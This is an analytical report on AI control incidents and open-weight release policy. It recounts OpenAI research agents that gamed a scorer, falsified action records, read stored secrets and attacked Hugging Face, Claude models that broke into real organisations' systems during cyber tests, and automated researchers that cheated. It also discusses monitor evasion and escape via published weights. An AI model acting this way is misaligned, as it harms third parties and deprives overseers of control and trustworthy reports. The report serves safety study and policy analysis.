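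Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part, but most of the others probably never came across the message board. Of the 533 agents active on the board around the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

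An early account by Fortune (2026) reported that the agents searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were instead trying to learn how the program that scored them worked, so that they could trick it. The investigators used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. Around 60 were mainly interested in the scorer, and around 30 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Nobody had time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI's report, published on the same day, still describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

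Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. In OpenAI's tests, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and this 22% made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out what the hidden text must be without doing the exercise, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of them spent days on a joint project to deceive this check. OpenAI used no such check, so they could have submitted the text and received full marks.

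Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

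Some agents also ruined their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the result, occasionally after other agents had pressured them. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to the improvised message board.

### Warnings, detection and shutdown

The attack itself lasted three days, but the behaviour behind it began two months earlier. OpenAI's report gives this sequence of events:

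| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents |
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the shared service, and take it offline |
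| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence connecting its agents to the attack |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the internal model and of models derived from it |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its staff investigated twice before the attack, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how much the agents' messages mattered.

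Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, a week before the alert that led OpenAI to act. Wijk and colleagues think some external process ended their runs.

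That alert concerned a different intrusion, into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. It came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets (such as passwords and access keys), including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. These agents ran on another internal model, which belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra but was trained differently in the later stages. OpenAI found no effect on customer data.

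The shutdown worked. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that it had stopped all work with the family of research models and locked away their weights, though six days later it found one more version still in use. Two days after that first report, it halted training of the model responsible and its derivatives. This was a sacrifice for a company in a close race, and it is good evidence that developers can still stop a system once they recognise the danger, although in this case recognising it took 69 days from the first message.

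OpenAI has since tightened its rules and now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the 19 July tests before the agents read the secrets. It's less clear whether it would have stopped the work after the 27 June alert, because staff investigated that alert, found the message board and still saw no reason to stop.

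### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests had left a connection open.

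The three models behaved differently:

| Model | Runs | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised the system as real in every run and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Suspected the truth, then reasoned its way back to believing in a simulation |
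| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because its newest model was the one that stopped. It also warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. That warning is warranted because the models faced different situations and the newest had already broken in before it stopped.

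Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate offers limited reassurance because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the other runs came across a real system they could attack. The earliest incident was in April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Once Anthropic looked, it found all three incidents in about a day. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began.

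Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That is plainly right about the open connection, and a model's attacks are partly excusable if it believes it is in an exercise. This defence is weaker for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real and continued. OpenAI, by contrast, describes its agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Those agents had to break out before they could attack anyone.

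### Reading what the systems write

Both companies learned about their models' motives mainly from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's agents planned their deceptions quite openly in that reasoning. They worked hard to falsify the records of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read that too. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people.

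OpenAI now wants automated monitors to read the reasoning and actions of every model with access to tools. It claims its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how explicit the agents' reasoning was, but OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what to look for.

OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, and Pachocki expects monitoring of written reasoning to become less reliable in general. A monitor that would have caught the July agents might therefore miss the same plan in a later model. Neither company's incidents show how often this would happen, because the reasoning was readable in both cases.

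Records of agents' actions can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These entries were all small, obvious tests, though better forgeries would have been harder to find. OpenAI writes that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if those logs differ from the ones Wijk and colleagues received.

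The investigation was itself a small, early example of AI overseeing AI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. In six days the investigation used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of it contained errors that the investigators took a while to notice. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made their analysis too favorable to the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents had lied to them, but aren't confident they would have caught it.

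They also write that they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI.

### AI systems that made other models safer

Anthropic has also tested whether AI systems can do useful safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, power seeking and flattery of the user's opinions. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model for about half an hour and compared results.

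The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to a score of 1. Each misbehaviour had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. A method that made no progress on one test therefore scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

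The agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The leading method for each also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further checks worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. But some of the reductions were modest. In two runs on flattery that the researchers used to check their set-up, the complete system closed about 23% and 29% of the gap.

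The agents also did well against people. For seven of the ten problems, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and starting from a human idea didn't improve their results. The agents had an advantage, though, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the people had to submit an idea without trying it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people could choose the tests and refine the methods that agents find.

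A smaller experiment is more relevant to control because a slightly weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the early version's score for good behaviour reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best-scoring data set had only about 2,400 examples. If this still works with more capable models, a developer might use a system it already trusts to align the next one. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same score that the researchers report, and they didn't test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

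Some of the agents cheated. A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the system that approved its plans. None of the methods the researchers report came from cheating. This is a better result for AI oversight than the Hugging Face investigation, because a model caught copies of itself breaking the rules. The study can't show how much cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

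Chen and colleagues deliberately chose ten problems that already had tests that could expose a method that didn't work. Their results therefore don't contradict the argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that much safety research has no such clear measure of success. Without one, the paper argues, automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents spot, even if no system is trying to sabotage anything.

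Anthropic's own assessment of its recent models is fairly reassuring. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, the company rates the risk from misalignment as "low". Anthropic can examine the model more closely than anyone else, so its judgement is informed, but it covers the model as Anthropic uses it today and isn't a forecast for one that can run a research programme.

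### How far the evidence extends to automated researchers

The Hugging Face attack depended on an unusual combination of circumstances. OpenAI had told its agents to practise hacking, given many of them impossible exercises and let some work for days with more computing power than its customers can use. The agents also had access to a shared service. A company can change each of these circumstances without solving any deep problem in AI safety.

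But the first message came from a task unrelated to hacking, in which the agent needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. Four days earlier, another agent had tried to reach the internet because its spreadsheet task required documents it couldn't open. Scientists often run into missing data and unanswerable questions, and a competent one reports that the experiment failed. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up. They were more likely to join the message board when their task was harder and when they reasoned for longer, and automated researchers will have hard tasks and a lot of time to reason.

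OpenAI later reviewed the model's training and found that cheating and attempts to get into systems outside the task had become more common as training went on, because they sometimes earned a reward. The same could happen with any model whose developer rewards results and can't check how the model got them. OpenAI plans to look for such behaviour during training and penalise it. If that works, July's agents will be a poor guide to how later ones behave.

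OpenAI also says its usual safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that its coding product uses reduced the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. But automated researchers will work inside the company, and OpenAI acknowledges that research often runs without the protections it gives customers. Such safeguards will help keep automated researchers under control only if OpenAI uses equally strong ones for its own experiments.

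None of these cases involved a system secretly pursuing an aim of its own over months. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no run in which Claude pursued a goal of its own. This is some evidence against the more alarming interpretations. It is weaker evidence about systems that could plan further ahead, because a system with the goal of altering its successor would have good reason to behave well until it had the chance.

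Companies found and contained these incidents, but that is similarly limited as evidence. Breaking into another company's servers leaves traces that the victim can find. If an agent quietly weakened a safety test, no other company would notice, and the agent's developer might never find out. Nobody can estimate the number of undetected cases from the detected ones, although Anthropic's review shows that searching old records can uncover more.

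Reports by developers can't settle these doubts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' account, and it did withhold some details of how it had trained the model. Wijk and colleagues write that, apart from redactions they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they had no access to the main model. They also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. For now, outsiders have only OpenAI's explanation of why its models behaved as they did. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to answer such questions after serious incidents and to check whether the developer's fixes address the cause, which could take weeks or months.

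One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. OpenAI responded by halting a model. Such a halt will disrupt companies more once agents do most of their research.

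## How doubt about control bears on releasing model weights

OpenAI could stop the model behind most of July's attacks because it held every copy. If it had published the weights, it could have shut down only its own agents. A researcher who doubts that people can control automated scientists therefore has a reason to oppose open release even without the risk of criminal use. But the same doubt can also be a reason for open release, because outsiders can hardly work on controlling models they can't examine.

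### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a model on its own machines can intervene at any time. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the ways it can do so and point out that the developer loses all of them for every downloaded copy.

| Aim | With a hosted model | With published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The developer can look for abuse in requests and records | It sees only what other people report or publish |
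| Limit | It can cap usage, check identities and close accounts | It can write a licence, which is hard to enforce |
| Update | It can change the model for every user at once | It can publish a new version, which nobody has to install |
| Withdraw | It can switch the model off | It can ask websites to delete the files, but existing copies still work |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI couldn't recall the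 copies people had already downloaded.

Deleting model weights from popular websites still significantly hinders many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though determined people can find copies elsewhere. Licences are a weaker barrier. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite licence terms that forbade it.

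After releasing a model's weights, a developer can influence the model only through what it trained into them, and other people can undo much of that. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Users can also weaken this safety training by accident when they fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), and standard tests often miss the change. A developer's tests of the original model are therefore a poor guide to the versions that others make from it.

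Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding defences after training, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. The Safety Report puts the difference at a factor of ten. But Casper and colleagues find that filtering works for whole fields of science and not for simpler tendencies, such as producing toxic text. Misalignment is more like a tendency than a body of facts, so filtering will probably help less against loss of control than against biological weapons. A developer that wants to release an automated AI researcher also can't leave AI research out of the training data.

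### Misuse and loss of control after release

Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm and has the skill and equipment to do it. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still deter an amateur, and the police can arrest either. Hardware requirements also limit who can run the largest models. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 AI chips for its open-weight model Kimi K3.

A university or a drug company could run a published research system for good reasons and still lose control of it, because it monitors the system badly or because its own fine-tuning has made the model misaligned. Releasing the weights means that every operator has to keep control of every copy, including modified versions, where previously only one company had to keep control.

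Suppose, for illustration, that each operator of a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing control of it in a given year, independently of the others. With a thousand operators, the chance that at least one loses control that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. In practice the failures wouldn't be independent, because copies of the same weights share the same faults. That lowers the chance that at least one operator loses control, but raises the chance that many do together. A developer that finds a fault can publish a fix, but it will help only the operators who install it.

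Most of these failures would probably be small and end when somebody switched off a machine. People who download a model's weights control their copies, so publishing weights is not in itself a loss of control. But publishing them would make a lasting escape easier in one respect, because an escaped agent could download its own weights instead of stealing them. The agent would still need enough chips to run on.

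Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave loss of control out of the list of risks in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release worsens it. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the question. The incidents of 2026 give their view some support, because the agents that broke into other organisations' systems ran on models whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic had not released.

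But such evidence would be missing for other reasons too. No open-weight model yet has human-level research ability, and Tse and colleagues themselves describe how little anyone can see of what people do with downloaded copies. They promise to add loss of control to the list if evidence appears, but by then the developer could not recall the model that provided the evidence.

### The case for openness

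*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models: wider access, easier customisation, local use, no way to withdraw access and no way to monitor use. Users often value these properties for the same reasons developers worry about them.

For anyone concerned about control, the most important benefit of releasing weights is outside safety research. Some research on what happens inside a model requires the weights, which a programming interface doesn't provide. Casper and colleagues note that once the Chinese company DeepSeek had published R1, independent researchers could study the safety of a model near the frontier. Outsiders can also use the weights to check a developer's claims about its model, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't do for the main model. If Zachary Kenton is right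 that good oversight is possible but needs more people and time, open release could help by letting more people work on it.

A developer could instead give access only to researchers it has vetted. This would allow much of the same work at less risk, but the developer would then choose who examines its model. Researchers can also study many problems in weaker models that are already public, though not faults that appear only in the most capable ones.

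Open release is also a check on concentrated power. If a few companies had the only automated scientists, everyone else would depend on them for new knowledge, even if those companies kept perfect control of their systems. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights lower the barriers for new competitors and let more people take part in evaluating and governing AI. But publishing the weights wouldn't spread power equally, because whoever owned the most chips could still run the most copies.

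Developers' preferences are a poor guide to whether model weights should be released. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model protects a company's subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company that publishes a model may be trying to undercut a competitor, while other people are harmed by any misuse.

People who run a model locally can keep sensitive data on their own machines, work without an internet connection and adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. For them, irreversibility is an advantage, because no company can withdraw or alter a model they depend on. Governments want this security too. Commey describes a June 2026 US memorandum on AI in national security that requires agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling or substantially changing critical systems.

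Hugging Face needed a local model to investigate the July attack. Its staff first gave records of the attack to commercial models, which refused to process them because they contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events without sending them to an outside model provider. As Commey says, one incident can't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders, but it shows that withholding can hurt the people it is meant to protect.

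### How long withholding delays others

Supporters of openness also argue that withholding a model achieves little if somebody else soon publishes a similar one. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The average gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests of ability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

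The lag depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's estimate, the true lag would be seven or eight months. But the post also warns that people often test open models through outside providers that may run them badly, which would overstate the lag.

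None of these figures measures the ability to do research. They also compare models that are available outside the companies that built them. Developers use their best systems internally first, so open models probably trail those systems by more. The lag reflects developers' choices as well as their abilities, and it would grow if the leading open-weight developers decided not to publish models above some level of capability.

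Even a four-month delay may be valuable, because at the tenfold research pace in Ord's example, researchers would make more than three years of ordinary progress in that time. Developers could use the delay to find faults and build defences, provided that safety research sped up as well.

### Marginal risk and small steps

Because others may publish similar models anyway, many analysts judge a release by its marginal risk. To estimate it, a developer would compare what people can already do using other models and tools to what they could do with the new model, including after removing its safeguards. Tse and colleagues report that most current evaluations don't make this comparison systematically. They recommend the strictest testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below.

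Even careful comparisons between a new model and those already released can miss a growing danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable by itself. For example, suppose ten developers in turn publish a slightly better model, and each model adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added little risk, but together the ten models have added five points.

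Marginal risk is also a better guide to misuse than to loss of control. A terrorist who already has one capable model gains little from another equally good one. But two equally capable models can be misaligned in different ways, so the second could bring a new chance of losing control even if the first has proved safe. So a developer worried about control can't assume its release is harmless just because a competitor has published an equally capable model.

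### A model of whom withholding delays

Commey has built a mathematical model of the choice between withholding and release. It includes three groups of people: sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; opportunists, who will misuse a system only if it is easy to get; and defenders, such as the many people who maintain and protect software. If a developer withholds its system, the adversaries and defenders look for a substitute. They might build one, steal one or wait for a foreign release. Each option gets a score for its effect on society:

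welfare = total over time of (benefits − harm) − one-time irreversible loss

Benefits and harms count for less the later they occur. The irreversible loss covers damage that happens because nobody can recall the weights.

Withholding helps most if it delays attackers for longer than defenders. Commey assumes that a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. In his baseline, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is:

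e^(−λt)

After one year of withholding, the chance of still lacking a substitute is about 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders. If the system is equally useful to both, immediate release would therefore help defenders more. If adversaries instead got substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5, the chances would be 82% and 22%, and release would mainly help adversaries. Opportunists have few ways to get a substitute, so they gain almost the full benefit of a release in either case.

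Commey compares four policies, including one that gives selected defenders the system first and publishes it later:

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of 2,048 combinations of inputs in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then everyone | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

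Controlled access works best when opportunistic misuse would be severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. Releasing the weights works better when those adversaries find substitutes quickly, but only if wide access also improves defence and defenders can start using the system fast enough.

A head start for defenders helps only if they use it before attackers catch up. With Commey's baseline rates, a selected defender has about a 70% chance of putting protection in place within a one-year head start and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders are slow and adversaries fast, that chance can fall to 11%. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who take months to install a fix would gain little from a short head start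 against attackers with such a model.

The percentages in the table are the shares of input combinations in which each policy came out best, not probabilities that a policy is right. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the trade-offs work, and their range affects the results a good deal. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrow range and 32.3% with a wide one. Nobody has measured how quickly adversaries and defenders obtain substitutes, how many opportunists a release would create, or how often safeguards block legitimate work.

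A further limitation, more important for control, is that all the harm in the calculation comes from people who misuse the system, apart from the irreversible loss. Harm from a system that escaped everyone's control would have to be part of that loss, and Commey assumes the loss's value. In the baseline it is 0.38 for open weights with safeguards. Raising it by about 0.35 would make immediate release worse than controlled access, even if people's behavior didn't change. The welfare model therefore can't settle a disagreement about control, because its result depends on what one already assumes about control.

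### A worked example

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how such a disagreement can determine whether a developer should publish. The developer can publish a new research system's weights now or wait a year. If it waits, society loses 12 units of benefit, for example from delayed discoveries. If it publishes now, there is a probability p that people lose control of a copy and suffer 1,000 units of harm. Waiting gives the developer time to find and correct the fault in its own system, but a probability of p/2 of the same harm remains because others release similar models.

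The expected loss that publishing now adds is:

p × (1 − 0.5) × 1,000 = 500 × p

If p is 2%, the added loss is 10 units, less than the 12 units lost by waiting, so the developer should publish. If p is 5%, the added loss is 25 units, so the developer should wait. The two choices are equally good when p is 12 ÷ 500, or 2.4%.

Two researchers could therefore agree about the benefits of openness, the size of the harm and what competitors will do, and still give opposite advice because one puts the chance of losing control at 2% and the other at 5%. No existing test could show which is right. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave answers that differed by far more than three percentage points, but those answers can't be used as p because they cover all future AI systems. Someone who sees a 10% risk from all of them may see a very small risk from any single release.

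Changing another input can also reverse the decision:

| Change to the example | p | Added loss from publishing now | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is 2,000 units | 2% | 20 | 12 | Wait |
| Only 20% of the probability would remain anyway | 2% | 16 | 12 | Wait |
| 80% of the probability would remain anyway | 5% | 10 | 12 | Publish |
| Waiting costs 30 units | 5% | 25 | 30 | Publish |
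| Waiting has only a 40% chance of averting the harm | 5% | 10 | 12 | Publish |

Some of these inputs also depend on beliefs about control. A researcher who thinks a loss of control could be permanent will put the harm far above 1,000 units. At 10,000 units, even a 0.3% chance would justify waiting. A researcher who thinks nobody could make the system safe within a year has less reason to wait only a year, however worried they are. If making it safe took five years and each year of waiting meant a loss of 12 units, the total loss would be 60 units, and p would have to be above 12% to justify waiting.

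The share of the probability that would remain even if the developer waited is just as uncertain. A short lag between open and closed models suggests a high share, since others will soon publish something similar. But if each new model could be misaligned in its own way, the share would be lower, because waiting would remove a risk that competitors' models don't replace.

Developers can also learn more about p before they release the weights, which they can't undo. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered wider access on hosted machines, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A stage like this is less of a sacrifice than delaying release by a year, and it lets the developer withdraw the model if something goes wrong. But it has to last long enough for faults to appear. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after opening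 hosted access, whereas OpenAI took 69 days to recognise what its own agents were doing on its own machines.

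## What developers and governments do about open release

Before publishing a model's weights, developers mostly test whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into computers. Many AI companies have safety policies that commit them to adding safeguards, limiting access or holding a model back if its abilities cross a threshold. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that in April 2026 nearly all the published policies had thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

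OpenAI has also tested a model's ability to do AI research before publishing its weights, and Meta has assessed the risk of loss of control before launching a closed model. The two companies may seldom have to apply their policies to a harder release decision if developers keep models that can do research for internal use, as many of the researchers in Field's interviews expected.

### What OpenAI tested before publishing gpt-oss

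In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in a category if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b was below High in all three categories.

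People who download a model can retrain it, so testing only the unmodified version is not enough. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology problems with a web browser and another on hacking exercises. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

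On almost every test, the altered versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High. No model completed any of five simulated attacks on a computer network, even with hints. In biology, other open models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests, so Wallace and colleagues expected the release to add only a little risk. Because they hadn't retrained those other models in the same way, they may have overstated the added risk.

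For self-improvement, OpenAI tested only the unmodified models. It ran three tests, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the full version of the same document. The models had to fix real software faults, reproduce changes that OpenAI's employees had made to the company's code, and replicate published AI papers from scratch. They didn't outperform OpenAI's existing closed models on any of the three tests. On the second, they scored two percentage points below the closed model o4-mini.

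Wallace and colleagues give two reasons for leaving self-improvement out of the worst-case tests: the model wasn't close to the High threshold, and a little extra training was unlikely to improve the relevant abilities much. The first reason was fair for a model of mid-2025. They didn't test the second, which would matter a great deal for a model near the threshold. OpenAI now says it has an automated research intern, so it couldn't use the first reason to justify publishing that system's weights.

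None of the three self-improvement tests measured whether the model would resist human control. During training, OpenAI did not directly reward or penalize the models' written reasoning, because earlier research had found that models punished for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. Operators who download gpt-oss can therefore monitor its reasoning for signs of misbehavior, though an operator who retrains the model can lose that benefit without noticing.

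METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang served as outside reviewers of the retraining method. They saw a draft paper and some unpublished details, and had an hour to ask questions. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. Their review covered the two misuse categories, but OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decided that even the altered model was below High in those categories.

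### Meta's framework and Muse Glimmer

Meta has published more about its tests since it began keeping its best models closed. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues criticised it for publishing the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework, though Meta hadn't promised one in the framework.

Meta replaced that framework in April 2026, as *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced. That month it also released the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* on its new closed model, Muse Spark. The report has sections on loss of control, chemical and biological risk, and cybersecurity, and presents all three as evidence for the decision to launch. Meta therefore considered loss of control in a release decision, though that decision was not about open release. The report also describes how Meta secures the model's weights,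 and publishing the weights would end that protection.

Four months later Meta returned to open release with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta distilled the model, training it to imitate the larger Muse model, and intended it for agents that run on people's own machines. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives it 35 points on an index of general ability, compared with 57 for Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.2. Three open models from other developers already scored between 36 and 38, so the release was easy to justify on marginal risk. It therefore shows little about what Meta would do with a model that could carry out research.

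Muse Spark 1.2 would be a harder case. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, it promised to publish the stronger model's weights within weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). In an essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for American open models and criticised US restrictions that he said benefit foreign labs (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). For an open release, Meta would have to repeat any loss-of-control assessment that assumes it runs the model itself, this time considering operators who retrain the model, give it new tools and don't monitor it.

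### Chinese developers and the November 2026 framework

Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 is the best-documented release process among the leading Chinese developers. The company said it was concerned about dual use, meaning abilities that help attackers as well as legitimate users. Tse and colleagues describe the stages but give no results or thresholds, and they don't mention any test of research ability or loss of control.

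They describe no comparable process at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, though these companies may have one. They cite the peer review of DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model as good practice. But *Nature* published that paper in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek published the weights, so readers of the reviewed paper could no longer influence the release.

The framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI is more explicit about loss of control than any of these releases. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model with ordinary documentation, but should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and should suspend the release of a red one until it has evaluated the model again. A model is red if it crosses a "red line", which marks an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable. The red lines, one of which concerns loss of control,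 come from a general framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026.

On paper, fear of losing control can stop an open release. But Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks, so a developer that follows the framework has a red line without guidance on how an open release might cross it. For malicious use, they argue that an open model should cross the threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, since more people can alter it and no one supervises them all. The same reasoning seems to apply to loss of control, because some of those people will supervise their copies badly.

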